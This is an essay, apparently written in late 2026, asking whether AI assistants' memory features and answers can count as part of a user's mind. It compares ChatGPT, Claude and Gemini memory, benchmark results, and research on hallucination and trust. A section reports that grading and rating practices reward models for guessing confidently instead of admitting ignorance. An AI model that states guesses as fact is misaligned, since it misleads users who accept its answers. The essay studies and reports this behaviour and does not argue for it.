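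A third design keeps old conversations as they are and searches them when needed. Claude does this for paying users, who can ask what they discussed about a subject and see links to the original chats. Google extends the search beyond conversations by letting subscribers in the United States give Gemini access to their email, calendar and photos. Gemini might then find Nora's address in a message that Otto never mentioned to it.

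The fourth design is a file that the user writes. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, reads a plain-text file called CLAUDE.md at the start of every session. Anthropic advises users to add to it when they repeat a correction from the last session, and to keep it under 200 lines because Claude follows longer files less well. Claude also keeps its own notes, based on the user's corrections and preferences.

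### How a search finds an old remark

Claude's search uses retrieval-augmented generation, the method behind the small assistant that Smart and colleagues built from Clark's writings. In their system each embedding, the list of numbers that represents a text's meaning, has 1,536 numbers. The application ranks the stored pieces of text by the distance between their embeddings and the question's:

d(q, c) = Σᵢ (qᵢ − cᵢ)²

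Here qᵢ is the i-th number for the question and cᵢ is the i-th number for a stored piece. A small distance means the question and the piece are similar in meaning. The application puts the closest pieces into the context window so the model can use them in its answer.

The table gives a worked example of Otto's question in June, "Where does Nora live?", using invented embeddings of only two numbers. The question's embedding is (0.8, 0.6).

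| What Otto once said | Embedding | Distance from the question |
|---|---|---|
| "Nora lives at 18 Mill Road." (March) | (0.9, 0.5) | 0.02 |
| "I helped Nora carry her boxes up to the flat on Canal Street." (May) | (0.6, 0.7) | 0.05 |
| "What can I cook with leeks?" (April) | (0.1, 0.9) | 0.58 |

The search correctly leaves out the leeks, but it ranks the March remark above the one from May because the distance measures similarity of meaning and ignores dates. If the application inserts only the closest piece, nothing the model receives indicates that Nora has moved. Even with the two closest pieces, the model still has to infer the move from the boxes.

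Whether a search finds a detail also depends on the size of the pieces the text is split into. Smart and colleagues split Clark's publications into paragraphs averaging 156 tokens and, separately, into sections averaging 1,146. When they asked about Clark's cat, Lolo, the search through paragraphs found one that named the cat. The search through sections found nothing about Lolo, and the model's response did not reflect that Clark had a cat. A section's embedding represents its general subject, so a search can miss a passing mention. It could miss Nora's address, for example, if Otto gave it once in a long conversation about birthday presents.

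### From March to June

Otto's address can be lost or become incorrect at five points. First, the assistant may never save it. OpenAI says that ChatGPT does not retain every detail of every conversation. OpenAI's *How does “Reference saved memories” work?* advises people to use saved memories for anything ChatGPT should always remember. This is sensible advice, but it requires Otto to know in advance what he will need. An assistant may also exclude some subjects. Claude never saves financial account numbers or immigration status, and it saves nothing about health unless the user allows it. By default, then, it would not remember that Otto has Alzheimer's disease, which might be the most useful thing for it to know about him.

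Second, the application may summarize the address wrongly, for example by recording only that Nora lives near the river. Later updates to a summary can also introduce errors. In OpenAI's example of a good update, ChatGPT has a note about an upcoming trip to Singapore and, once the dates have passed, rewrites it to say that the trip took place. If the user canceled the trip without mentioning it, this update replaces an accurate record of a plan with a false record of a trip.

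Third, the address may be out of date. OpenAI says its saved memories tend to go stale, and a search does not necessarily solve the problem. *StaleBench* (2026) added real facts that had changed over time to a memory store, in chronological order, and then asked about them. The old and new versions of a fact named the same person or thing, so they matched a question about equally well, and the search returned the old one 53 percent of the time.

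Fourth, the application may have the right address but fail to retrieve it. ChatGPT searches a user's history only when doing so is likely to improve the answer. If Otto gave Claude the address in a project, which is a separate workspace for related chats, a search from outside that project would not find it. A company that provides Claude to its staff can also turn memory off for everyone. The entries still exist, but employees can no longer use or read them.

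Finally, the model may not use the address even when it is in the context window. Anthropic warns that Claude treats memory files as context rather than binding settings, and may pick one instruction arbitrarily if two conflict.

If each of the five steps worked 95 percent of the time, independently of the others, Otto would get the right address in 0.95⁵, or about 77 percent, of cases. The same failures could happen with paper, since he could forget to write the address down, copy it wrong, leave the old one in place, fail to find the page, or read the address and then walk somewhere else. But with a notebook he carries out each step himself and can see it, whereas the application performs most of them where he can't see. When something goes wrong, he usually gets a well-worded answer that gives the wrong street.

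### What memory tests measure

The best-known test of this kind of memory is LongMemEval, published in 2025. *Agent Zero Memory* (2026) describes its 500 questions, which cover things the user said, things the assistant said, the user's preferences, facts scattered over several conversations, when something happened, and facts that later changed. The test also checks whether a system declines to answer when nobody stated the answer. In its larger version, each question comes with about 500 past conversations, which together average 1.5 million tokens according to *DeferMem* (2026).

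Systems now do well on LongMemEval. *Beyond Recall* (2026) puts published scores at 68 to 85 percent, depending on the provider, the model and the version of the test, and *Auditing Long-Term Memory Evaluation* (2026) cites a score of 95 percent that Mastra Research reported in February 2026. A system at that level could nearly always tell Otto an address he had stated plainly. *Beyond Recall* objects that every answer in the test is something a speaker literally said, so a high score does not show that the system has captured how a particular person reasons. This hardly matters for an address, but it matters more to Ruth, who wants help with refusals that sound like her.

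People often don't announce that a fact has changed. In *STALE*, Chao, Bai and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when a later remark makes an earlier one obsolete without contradicting it. In one example, a user says they cycle to work every day and months later mentions a broken leg. In another, a user who lives in Seattle talks about setting up utilities for a new apartment in Portland. The cycling example is harder because the assistant has to infer that an injury affects the user's commute, whereas both remarks in the Seattle example are about where the user lives.

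The researchers wrote 400 such cases with the help of language models, and experts checked them. They hid the two relevant conversations among unrelated ones, up to 150,000 tokens in all, and asked three questions about each case:

- **A direct question:** Does the user still cycle to work?
- **A question with an outdated assumption:** Since the user rides every day, can the assistant draw up a maintenance plan for the bike?
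- **An open request:** Can the assistant suggest a commute for this week?

The best model answered 55.2 percent of the 1,200 questions correctly. The models tested included GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which have since been replaced, so current systems may do better. Systems often retrieved the new information but acted on the old, and they often accepted an outdated assumption when the user's question contained one. This is a problem for someone like Otto, who relies on an assistant partly because his own memory can't correct such mistakes. If Nora has moved and he asks which bus goes to her place on Mill Road, he needs the assistant to tell him that she no longer lives there.

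Chao and colleagues built a prototype, CUPMem, that revises related memories as soon as new information comes in. *When Memory Updates but Behavior Does Not* (2026) found that CUPMem could still fail on open requests when its memories were correct, because the failures occurred when the model wrote its response. The paper proposes a check in which the system lists what its draft answer assumes about the user, marks each assumption as valid, stale or unknown, and can then repair the answer before the user sees it.

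OpenAI has run its own tests on successive versions of ChatGPT's memory. Windows Report's *OpenAI Upgrades ChatGPT Memory With Smarter Recall and Better Personalization* gives these results:

| Test | 2025 system | 2026 system |
|---|---|---|
| Using facts the user has given | 67.9% | 82.8% |
| Following the user's preferences | 55.3% | 71.3% |
| Staying correct as time passes | 52.2% | 75.1% |

The gains are large for one year. But even the new system failed to use a known fact correctly about one time in six, and it went wrong on a quarter of the prompts where the passage of time mattered. OpenAI built these prompts to depend on memory, so the figures don't measure how often an ordinary user has these problems. They do suggest that memory is much less reliable than access to the service. If Otto's assistant were down 0.5 percent of the time, he could almost always ask his question, but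 he might well get a poor answer.

Newer tests measure more than recall. *From Recall to Forgetting* (2026) counts an answer as correct only if it also avoids memories that later events have made invalid. *LongMemEval-V2* (2026) has 451 questions about records of software agents working on websites, and each question comes with 25 million to 115 million tokens of history. It tests whether a system can gain experience in a job, as a colleague does, which is closer to what Ruth would want from a long-term assistant than recall of single facts.

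### Digital Andy and its two problems

Smart and colleagues built an assistant called Digital Andy and asked whether a database extends its language model. They conclude that, in Digital Andy's case, it does not. They do not ask whether the model extends a human user, so their conclusion does not cover people like Ruth. However, the two problems they consider are also relevant to a person's stored memories.

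The first problem is redundancy. Smart and colleagues asked the model 20 questions with and without the paragraphs from Clark's works. When they told it to answer as Clark but gave it no paragraphs, it still answered some questions about as well as it had with them, evidently because its training had included his ideas. So perhaps the database added nothing that the model lacked, whereas Otto's notebook holds an address he does not remember.

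They conclude that duplication alone does not rule out extended cognition. If Inga also kept a notebook and acted on what she read there, it would guide her just as Otto's guides him, even though she could have remembered the address. Likewise, paper contributes just as much to multiplying 777 by 999 when the person using it could have done the sum mentally. But if Inga opened her notebook, disregarded it and relied on memory, the notebook would not count as part of her mind. The retrieved text therefore has to influence the answer, and Smart and colleagues found signs that it did. One question was about the Dark Room Problem, a puzzle for the theory that brains work by predicting their sensory input. The model connected the puzzle with that theory when its context window included sections of Clark's work, but not otherwise.

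The agency problem proved more serious. The application starts the search, and the model does not. The application also calls the model and passes on its reply, so one could equally say that the model extends the application. Smart and colleagues consider a version in which a man named George looks things up for Otto. Otto might still count as having the beliefs if George acts at Otto's request or anticipates what he needs, but the application does not relate to the model in either way. Their negative verdict rests on this point, though they note that the verdict is the view of Smart, the lead author, and that the three of them do not all agree about how much the problem matters.

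The verdict also depends on how the system was built. In newer systems, the model can trigger a search itself, for instance when its first attempt at an answer contains many low-probability tokens. Smart and colleagues think this design deals with both problems, because the model starts the search and does so only when its own parameters fall short. Claude's search of past chats appears as a step the model takes during the conversation, so Claude is closer to this design than Digital Andy is.

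### Whether anyone consults the store

When a person is again in Otto's role, redundancy can arise in two ways. One is that Ruth may remember her sister's birthday when the assistant has also stored it. By Smart and colleagues' reasoning, this is harmless, and the stored date contributes whenever she acts on it instead of on her own memory.

The model's parameters are a second possible source of the same information, and a more problematic one. Suppose Otto has told his assistant where the Museum of Modern Art is. If the model produces the address from its training, it has not used the entry he supplied, but he cannot tell this from the answer unless the entry and the training disagree. Nora's address is private, so the assistant can get it only from the store.

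*The Library Theorem* (Mainen, 2026) gives an example of a model not consulting its store. Its theorem is that finding one page among N takes (N + 1)/2 readings on average without an index, and at most ⌈log_b N⌉ + 1 with one, where b is the number of branches at each level of the index. With 1,000 pages and b = 10, that is about 500 readings without an index and at most 4 with one. Mainen tested this by having GPT-4o-mini find entries in a store with ten entries to a page. When the store held 500 entries of random strings, the model typically read 21 pages without an index and one page with an index. When Mainen shuffled the index so that it pointed to the wrong pages, accuracy fell from 94 to 58 percent, which shows that the model had been relying on the index.

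With a two-level index, the model made no errors on plain numbers, but on encyclopedia facts, which were probably in its training data, its accuracy was 90 percent for 100 entries and only 27 percent for 200. In 22 of the 30 trials with 200 entries, the model used up its token allowance, and in most trials it never opened a page of entries. Mainen thinks the model produced plausible answers from its parameters instead of following the steps. With a one-level index, however, the model got every 200-entry encyclopedia trial right, so the failures came from familiar content combined with a longer procedure, not from familiarity alone. Mainen repeated only the random-string tests with GPT-5.4, which made no errors, so the experiments do not show whether newer models also fail to look up familiar material.

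Mainen concludes from this that an outside store extends a system only if the system consults it, and that a model that ignores the store because it "already knows" is working alone. The shuffled index also suggests a way to check whether the store is being used. Clark and Chalmers changed the entry in Otto's notebook to show that it guides him, and Twin Otto, who has the changed entry, goes to 51st Street. Ruth could test her assistant the same way by changing the saved date of her sister's birthday and asking again in a new thread. If the answer doesn't change, the saved date is not what guides her.

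The agency problem also looks different for a person. When Otto asks where Nora lives, he starts the process just as he does when he opens a notebook, and the application takes George's role. But assistants also use memories without being asked. ChatGPT selects which stored information is relevant to a request, so when Ruth asks for a restaurant, it may add to her request that she is a vegetarian without telling her. She did not start that search and may not know it happened.

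This alone should not disqualify the memory, since much human recollection is involuntary. Inga does not decide to remember that she dislikes olives when she reads a menu. Under the parity principle, we should treat the two cases alike unless they differ in something other than location. They differ in access: Inga is aware of what she remembers and can act on it or dismiss it, while Ruth sees only a list of restaurants that the model has already used the memory to shape. OpenAI addresses this by displaying sources under a response, which can include the saved memory or past chat that contributed, though they may not cover every factor. Ruth is in something like Inga's position when the display works. Otherwise, the stored fact influences her choice without becoming available to her, and anyone able to alter it could influence her too.

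### Readable files and hidden summaries

Saved memory comes in forms that differ in how much the user writes and can see. The table compares them with Otto's notebook.

| | Otto's notebook | File the user writes | List of saved facts or topics | Background summary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who writes the entries | Otto | The user | Usually the assistant, sometimes on request | The assistant |
| Whether the user can read all of it | Yes | Yes | Yes | Not necessarily, since the visible page may omit details |
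| Who changes old entries | Otto | The user | The user or the assistant | The assistant, with corrections from the user |
| Who reads it when a question comes up | Otto | The model | The model | The model |

A file is the closest to the notebook. Its wording stays the same until the user changes it, and the user knows what it contains. Because the user put each entry there, a file can also satisfy the condition of past endorsement, which a summary composed in the background may not. When OpenAI began to replace its list of saved memories, one user objected in *Memory Summary should not replace Saved Memories*, a thread on the company's forum. The user had treated the list as "a lightweight configuration layer" and called the change "really disruptive". They had used the list much as Otto uses his notebook, to keep exact entries that would not change.

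Mistakes are also easier to correct in a file. Otto crosses out an old address once. A user can edit a topic in Claude's list, and the change applies to every later conversation. To remove a fact from ChatGPT completely, a user has to delete the saved memory and the chat where they first mentioned it, then remove it from anywhere else it appears, such as the summary or a connected app. Google tells Gemini users to delete every chat that contains the fact and disconnect the app that holds it, because Gemini could find it again in either one.

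Under the parity principle, however, readability has no special weight. Inga cannot read through her memory to check it for errors. In several respects, a background summary is more like her memory than a file is, because the system automatically selects, condenses and revises its contents. Clark granted that biological memory is active in this way, while a notebook is static. If biological memory can contain beliefs, then being active does not rule out a summary containing them too.

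At present, the summary is less reliable than Inga's memory at guiding what she does. Her dislike of olives affects her choice nearly every time she orders a meal. ChatGPT followed its users' preferences in 71 percent of OpenAI's tests. That is perhaps enough to say that the system has some grasp of a person's tastes, but it is weak support for saying that those tastes are partly located in the system. The figure has risen by 16 percentage points in a year, so this objection could soon lose its force. But the user would still be unable to see what the summary contains. This matters more for a summary than for Inga's memory, because she has had a lifetime of acting on her memories to learn where they fail.

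Otto should keep Nora's address in a file. The file will preserve the house number, and if the model fails to use the entry or the service is down, he can open the file and read the address himself. He is then using it exactly as he used his notebook, without the assistant. The assistant is useful when the file has grown too long for him to search or he cannot think of the right word to look for, but he then faces all the risks of retrieval again.

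Users can sometimes take their stored memories with them when they change models. Anthropic lets users export Claude's memory and import memories from other assistants, although it describes the feature as experimental. An individual subscriber whose model is retired may therefore be able to give its successor the same entries.

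## Whether the answers are true and users can tell

A new model won't make Otto's saved entries more accurate. If he saved the wrong house number for Nora, any assistant that reads his file correctly will send him to the wrong house. The number would still be part of what he believes, like Twin Otto's wrong address for the museum.

An assistant that makes errors can still be part of Ruth's mind, but the errors can indirectly prevent this. If wrong train times make her late twice in a week, she will probably start checking the times the assistant gives her, and she will then no longer accept its answers automatically. This happens only if she notices the errors. Errors also limit what she knows, since nobody can know something false.

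### When an extended belief is knowledge

A true belief can fall short of knowledge. The philosopher Keith Lehrer imagined a man called TrueTemp, who doesn't know that a device in his head regularly gives him accurate beliefs about the temperature. Carter and Kallestrup (2018) report in *Extended circularity* that many philosophers deny that he knows the temperature, even if he is never wrong. A common explanation is that the device is responsible for his accuracy. On this view, a person knows something only if they are right in significant part because of their own cognitive ability. An outside device can contribute to that ability only once it is integrated with the rest of the person's thinking. TrueTemp's device seems to meet all of Clark's conditions without being integrated.

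Duncan Pritchard applies the same reasoning to Otto. If Otto consulted a reliable device without knowing where its information came from or that it was reliable, Pritchard finds it hard to see how Otto's true beliefs could be knowledge. Carter and Kallestrup therefore add to Clark's three conditions a requirement that the person endorse the resource as reliable at some point. The endorsement needs good grounds, because TrueTemp would be no better off if he trusted his device because of a message in a fortune cookie. It also can't rest on the resource's own claims to be reliable.

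One objection is that Inga and young children know many things without ever having endorsed the reliability of their memories. Carter and Kallestrup suggest that defenders of extended cognition could waive the condition when a resource replaces a capacity that people normally have from birth. That might exempt Otto's notebook, which replaces his failing memory, but it would not exempt Ruth's assistant when it tells her about housing law, since nobody is born with that information.

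According to Carter and Kallestrup, Palermos first proposed continuous interaction as an addition to Clark's three conditions, and later argued that any resource that meets this requirement already meets those three. Interaction could also help with knowledge, because someone who works back and forth with a resource has more chances to notice that something is wrong. Ruth has those chances when she works on her budget, but few when she reads a single answer about her deposit.

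The assistant also has to do more than Otto's notebook. Carter and Kallestrup describe the notebook as at best conditionally reliable, meaning that it gives Otto mostly true beliefs if he wrote down true ones. Conditional reliability is enough for a saved birthday but not for the deposit, because Ruth has no earlier belief about the deposit for the assistant to preserve. In that case, the assistant has to be a good source of information as well as a good store.

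Ruth can at least check her assistant without arguing in a circle, by comparing its answers with timetables, official pages and her own experience. But a few successful checks are weak evidence that it is reliable. An assistant that is wrong 14 percent of the time would pass 20 independent checks in a row about one time in 20 (0.86²⁰ ≈ 0.05). Even if it answered every train question correctly, that would give her little reason to trust its answers about landlords.

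### Why models give confident wrong answers

Researchers call a plausible falsehood from a language model a hallucination. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) report that they asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew, and got three different wrong dates. They argue that such errors begin in pretraining, when a model learns to imitate a large body of text, and survive later training because of how developers grade models.

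Their argument about pretraining compares producing true statements with the simpler task of sorting statements into valid and invalid ones. It gives a lower limit on the model's error rate:

err ≥ 2 · err_sort − |V|/|E| − δ

Here err is the probability that the model produces an error, and err_sort is the share of statements that would be sorted wrongly if someone used the model's probabilities to separate valid statements from an equal number of random errors. |V| and |E| are the numbers of possible valid and erroneous statements. The last term, δ, measures one kind of miscalibration, which Kalai and colleagues expect to be small after pretraining. For a birthday there are 364 wrong dates, so |V|/|E| is tiny. If a model can't tell right dates from wrong ones at all, half the dates will be sorted wrongly, and the formula gives an error rate close to 100 percent.

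Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model can learn one only from text that states it. Kalai and colleagues use the share of such facts that appear exactly once in the training text to estimate how many a model will lack. If 20 percent of birthday facts appear once, a model should get at least about 20 percent of birthdays wrong after pretraining. Models seldom get Einstein's birthday wrong because it appears many times. A local rule about deposits may be more like a birthday that appears only once.

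These errors are not inevitable, since a model that always answered "I don't know" would never state a falsehood. Later training could teach a model to decline when it is likely to be wrong. But nine of the ten popular tests that Kalai and colleagues examined grade answers as simply right or wrong and give no credit for declining. A model that names a date at random has one chance in 365 of earning a point, which is better than none. Developers who train models to do well on such tests therefore encourage guessing. They propose stating a confidence threshold, t, in the instructions for each question and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. If the model has probability p of being right, its expected score for answering is

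p − (1 − p) · t/(1 − t)

The average score from answering is positive only when p, the model's chance of being right, is greater than the threshold t. With a threshold of 0.9, the penalty for a wrong answer is nine points, so a model with an 80 percent chance of being right would lose a point on average by answering.

Human ratings can push training in the same direction. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) points out that raters often prefer confident, fluent answers, so training on their ratings can reward a plausible invention over an admission of ignorance. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) describes a proof that no language model can match the truth on every possible input. But declining to answer also counts as a failure to match the truth, so the proof does not show that assistants have to assert falsehoods.

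Some errors have other causes and easier remedies. DeepSeek-V3 miscounted the letter D in "DEEPSEEK" in all ten trials. DeepSeek-R1, which works through problems in steps, spelled the word out and counted correctly. Web search helps with obscure facts, but Kalai and colleagues note that ordinary grading still rewards a guess when the search finds nothing conclusive.

### Error rates in late 2026

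Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* tests factual recall with difficult questions from several fields. Its main score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so declining to answer doesn't lower it. When the test launched in November 2025, even the best models scored only slightly above zero (Artificial Analysis, 2025). In autumn 2026, Gemini 4 Carbon led with 54, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46. The company has revised the test since then, so the scores are not strictly comparable, but the improvement is large.

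The percentage of wrong answers is the percentage of right answers minus the main score. The table gives this for three models, including GPT-5.5, which had the most right answers in Artificial Analysis' results earlier in 2026. The figures for Gemini 4 Carbon are limits because its share of right answers is known only to fall outside the top three, the lowest of which was 66 percent.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Not answered | Right when it answers |
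|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 57% | 37% | 6% | 61% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% | 22% | 10% | 76% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 66% or less | 12% or less | 22% or more | about 85% or more |

Fable 5.1 gave the most correct answers in autumn 2026, but someone who believed every answer would have picked up fewer falsehoods from Gemini 4 Carbon, because Gemini declined to answer more often. The last column matters most for a user who accepts answers automatically. The test's one-point penalty for a wrong answer corresponds to a threshold of 0.5 in Kalai and colleagues' scheme, so a model raises its expected score by answering when it has a 60 percent chance of being right. Ruth might want a much higher threshold when she asks about mixing wine and painkillers.

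These were hard questions, and an assistant that can search the web should do better than one relying on recall alone. The US midterm elections of November 2026 let researchers test assistants on practical questions with official answers. Gardner (2026), in *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information*, reports results from the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good, which put common Google searches to seven AI services. In an October sample, 13.9 percent of answers about how to vote contained an inaccurate or outdated factual claim, and 5.9 percent could have misled a voter, for instance into missing a deadline.

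On voting questions, one in three of Claude's answers was wrong or outdated, compared with one in four of Copilot's and one in ten of ChatGPT's. McQue (2026) reports in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* that Anthropic said some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used its developer interface, while the nonprofit said it got comparable results on the web. The services failed to answer 32 percent of voting questions in Spanish, compared with 14 percent of the same questions in English.

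Other tests that autumn also found many errors, although they applied different standards. *Voters Are Turning to AI for Election Help* (Nix, 2026) describes a study in which nearly a third of voting answers were incomplete or outdated, including some that said nothing false but left something out. In the Washington Post's *We asked AI chatbots to make voter guides*, Schaul and Duncan (2026) analyzed more than 3,000 guides that six chatbots produced for addresses across the country. ChatGPT listed a nonexistent Senate race in Missouri. Many errors came from websites that the chatbots cited, and some of those sites also appeared to be partly AI-generated. Searching the web can therefore replace a model's own errors with errors from web pages.

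Assistants should also be compared with what people would use instead. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) found that chatbots debunked false narratives about three-quarters of the time. Caulfield, an expert, told NPR that a teacher would be "ecstatic" if students did as well with an ordinary search engine. An assistant that is wrong one time in four may still be better than Ruth's own search. But she may accept its answers without the doubts she would probably have about some search results.

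### Model confidence and user confidence

An inaccurate source does less harm if people can tell which of its answers to doubt. This is where calibration matters. Keeling and Street (2024), in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, call a model's probability estimates calibrated if, for example, 80 percent of the statements to which it assigns a probability of 80 percent are true. They describe three ways to obtain such estimates, using the question of who directed the film *Fight Club*:

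- **Reports:** Researchers ask the model how confident it is that David Fincher directed the film, and it gives a percentage.
- **Consistency:** They ask who directed it 100 times. If the answer is Fincher 95 times, they infer a confidence of about 95 percent.
- **Output probabilities:** They ask whether it is true or false that Fincher directed it, and read off the probability that the model assigns to the word "True".

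Keeling and Street doubt that any of these methods reliably measures a real state of confidence in the model, if it has one. Ruth doesn't need to settle that question, because an estimate is useful to her as long as it matches the model's accuracy. But if a model repeats the same error every time, the consistency method will give the wrong answer a confidence estimate near 100%.

Models have some usable information about their own errors. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* cites evidence that larger models are reasonably well calibrated on multiple-choice and true-or-false questions. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) cites work by Xiong and colleagues showing that models often overstate their confidence when they express it in words or numbers, particularly on specialized subjects. The same paper describes a 2025 study by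 Steyvers and colleagues, which compared models' confidence with users' confidence in the same answers. Users overestimated the models' accuracy when they read the models' default explanations, so at least some of the information about which answers were doubtful was not reaching them.

Displaying a confidence score solves only part of the problem. Zhang and colleagues found in a 2020 study of earlier AI systems that scores brought people's trust closer to the system's accuracy but did not improve their decisions. If Ruth's assistant accurately rated each of ten answers as 80 percent likely to be right, she would know to expect about two errors but not which answers were wrong.

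### Explanations and false trust

An explanation might help her find them. Palod and colleagues tested this by showing high-school graduates eight problems each in mathematics, physics and chemistry from an Indian engineering entrance exam, along with DeepSeek-R1's answers, four of which were wrong. Participants could follow the problems but mostly couldn't solve them. They earned 25 cents each time they correctly judged whether an answer was right.

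Five groups of 25 people each saw different material. One group saw only the answers. Another also saw the reasoning trace, the text the model produces while working toward an answer, and a third saw a summary of it, as users of many commercial assistants do. The last two groups saw explanations written afterward, which argued for the answer in one group and gave arguments on both sides in the other.

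| What participants saw | Right answers they accepted | Wrong answers they accepted | Share of accepted answers that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% | 47.3% |
| Answer and reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 41.9% |
| Answer and summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 43.6% |
| Answer and arguments for it | 74.0% | 58.0% | 43.9% |
| Answer and arguments on both sides | 67.7% | 46.9% | 40.9% |

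Palod and colleagues conclude that only arguments on both sides help people tell right answers from wrong ones, while reasoning traces and one-sided explanations persuade people without informing them. Their figures only partly support this. One-sided arguments did lead people to accept more wrong answers. But people who saw the reasoning trace accepted far more right answers than those who saw only the answer, and no more wrong ones. They judged 60.4 percent of the answers correctly, the same share as the group that saw both sides. What the researchers call false trust was highest among people who saw no explanation.

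The differences are also uncertain, because each group judged only about 100 wrong answers. The seven-point gap between the group that saw both sides and the group that saw only the answer could easily be due to chance. The clearest result is that no kind of explanation made people good at the task. The best groups were right about 60 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

Prior knowledge helped much more. When participants saw only the model's answer to a problem, they judged 80 percent of cases correctly if they said they already knew the answer, but 47 percent if they said they could not solve it. This is a problem for Ruth, who usually consults her assistant because she doesn't know the answer. A feeling of understanding did not help much. When participants found a reasoning trace helpful, they accepted 87 percent of the answers, and 56 percent of their judgments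 were correct. When they found it unhelpful, they accepted 36 percent, and 67 percent of their judgments were correct.

Half the answers in the experiment were wrong, a far higher share than Ruth is likely to see. Suppose her assistant is right 90 percent of the time and she judges its answers as well as the people who saw only an answer. About 91 percent of the answers she accepts will be right, hardly more than the 90 percent she would get by accepting them all, and she will reject 40 percent of the right ones. If she also saw arguments on both sides, 93 percent of the answers she accepted would be right, and she would reject 32 percent of the right ones. Unless she can look things up, her judgment adds little to the assistant's accuracy.

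### Smooth answers from a hidden source

In *A phenomenology and epistemology of large language models*, Heersmink, de Rooij and colleagues explain why it is so difficult to match trust to trustworthiness. They begin with the familiar problem of how a layperson can decide which expert to believe. Laypeople usually can't assess an expert's evidence directly, but the philosopher Alvin Goldman has listed indirect signs they can use, including the expert's track record, possible biases and standing among other experts.

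Heersmink and colleagues argue that these signs are hard to use with a language model. Companies don't fully disclose the text they train it on, so users can't tell which subjects it covers well or which biases it may have picked up. Even specialists often can't explain why a model gave a particular answer. The researchers accept that human thinking is hidden too. But someone usually understands an ordinary instrument well enough to vouch for it, whereas no expert can vouch for everything a language model produces.

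AI assistants are very easy to use, and with practice, users stop noticing the interface. The answers are clear and read like a person's testimony, and people often take clarity and confidence as reasons to believe a speaker. In March 2023, ChatGPT told one of the researchers that Leonardo da Vinci painted the Mona Lisa in 1815, almost three centuries after his death. Users who know when Leonardo lived will notice the error, but to others the sentence looks just like a correct one.

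The argument is about chatbots from 2023. Assistants now often cite their sources, as Heersmink and colleagues recommended, and independent tests provide something like a track record. But a citation helps only if the user opens it and the page is reliable, and Schaul and Duncan found that many pages were not. Test results are also averages over questions that may be quite unlike Ruth's.

Heersmink and colleagues acknowledge that the other remedies (warnings, confidence scores and links) interrupt the conversation, because they encourage users to stop and think. Such interruptions weaken the case that the assistant is part of the user's mind, since ease of use and ease of interpretation both count toward integration on Heersmink's scale, and Clark requires users to endorse the answers more or less automatically. The qualities that make an assistant a good candidate for part of Ruth's mind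 therefore also make its errors harder for her to notice. Inga's memory is just as effortless to use and its workings are just as hidden, but she has learned over the years where it fails.

### Trust by subject

Ruth needs to learn the same sort of thing about her assistant, and she can't learn it from a general ranking. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI. None met the group's standard for an employee, though two of them lead its overall index of AI capabilities. Artificial Analysis similarly advises choosing a model for the particular use, rather than for its general performance, when knowledge matters.

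Train times are the easiest case because the assistant can look them up and Ruth finds out the same day if one is wrong. After a few months she will have good, independent grounds for trusting it about train times, so her true beliefs about them could count as knowledge even by Carter and Kallestrup's demanding standard.

Ruth's question about last night's rice is different because experience gives her little feedback. A model has probably seen advice on leftovers many times in training, and Kalai and colleagues' argument suggests that it should make fewer errors here than on obscure facts. But people often eat badly stored food without getting ill, so if Ruth follows bad advice and feels fine, she may wrongly conclude that it was good.

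Relying on the assistant's answer about the deposit is riskier. Like voting rules, deposit law varies from place to place and changes over time, and an outdated answer looks the same as a current one. If the assistant wrongly tells her to pay for repainting, she may pay and never discover the mistake. She should check the official page before paying.

Ruth supplies most of the figures for her budget and can redo the sums, so she can catch many errors herself. Tests of factual accuracy don't cover her request for help saying no to her sister. The assistant has only Ruth's account of her sister, and Ruth is the better judge of whether the wording will hurt.

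## Accepting answers without checking them

Ruth can judge the wording of a message to her sister as she reads it. With most other answers, checking takes extra work. It also weakens the case that the assistant is part of her mind, because Clark requires a person to accept what a resource provides more or less automatically, and by checking, Ruth treats the assistant as an outside source. But people have good reason to check an assistant whose wrong answers read just like its right ones. If Ruth accepts its answers without checking, she will come to believe some of its errors.

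### Whether a well-used assistant is only consulted

Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026), in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, conclude from this conflict that a well-used language model is "consulted, not extended". Their argument has three premises:

1. An outside resource is part of a person's mind only if the person automatically endorses what it provides.
2. People should not automatically endorse a language model's answers, because models make errors and express high confidence whether or not they are right.
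3. People who use a model well treat its answers as they should.

The conclusion follows, but it applies only to people who use a model well. Someone who accepts every answer without checking it still satisfies the endorsement condition, so if the other conditions hold too, the model is part of a careless user's mind but not a careful user's. This is odd but not absurd, because the extended mind thesis doesn't imply that a mind contains only what its owner was right to accept. Twin Otto's false notebook entry, for example, is still one of his beliefs.

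The claim that people should not accept a model's answers automatically is too general, because distrust can also lead to mistakes. Margondai and colleagues themselves cite a 2024 study by Goh and colleagues in which doctors using GPT-4 had a median score of 76 percent on diagnostic reasoning, compared with 74 percent for doctors without it. GPT-4 alone scored 92 percent, so the doctors would have done better to accept more of its answers. Margondai and colleagues call automatic endorsement the dominant failure when people work with AI, but they also describe radiologists who gave AI predictions too little weight, and they treat the two failures as symmetrical. Whether Ruth should check an answer depends on the subject, the stakes, and whether she has anything better to check it against.

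Margondai and colleagues also say that language models fail the classical conditions because they are "too capable to be automatically endorsed". But their argument is based on errors and misplaced confidence. A model that made fewer errors would be more capable, and people could reasonably trust it more.

Philosophers mostly dispute the first premise, that extended cognition requires automatic endorsement. But if people already accept nearly all of an assistant's answers, they meet this condition whether or not it is required.

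### How often people follow wrong answers

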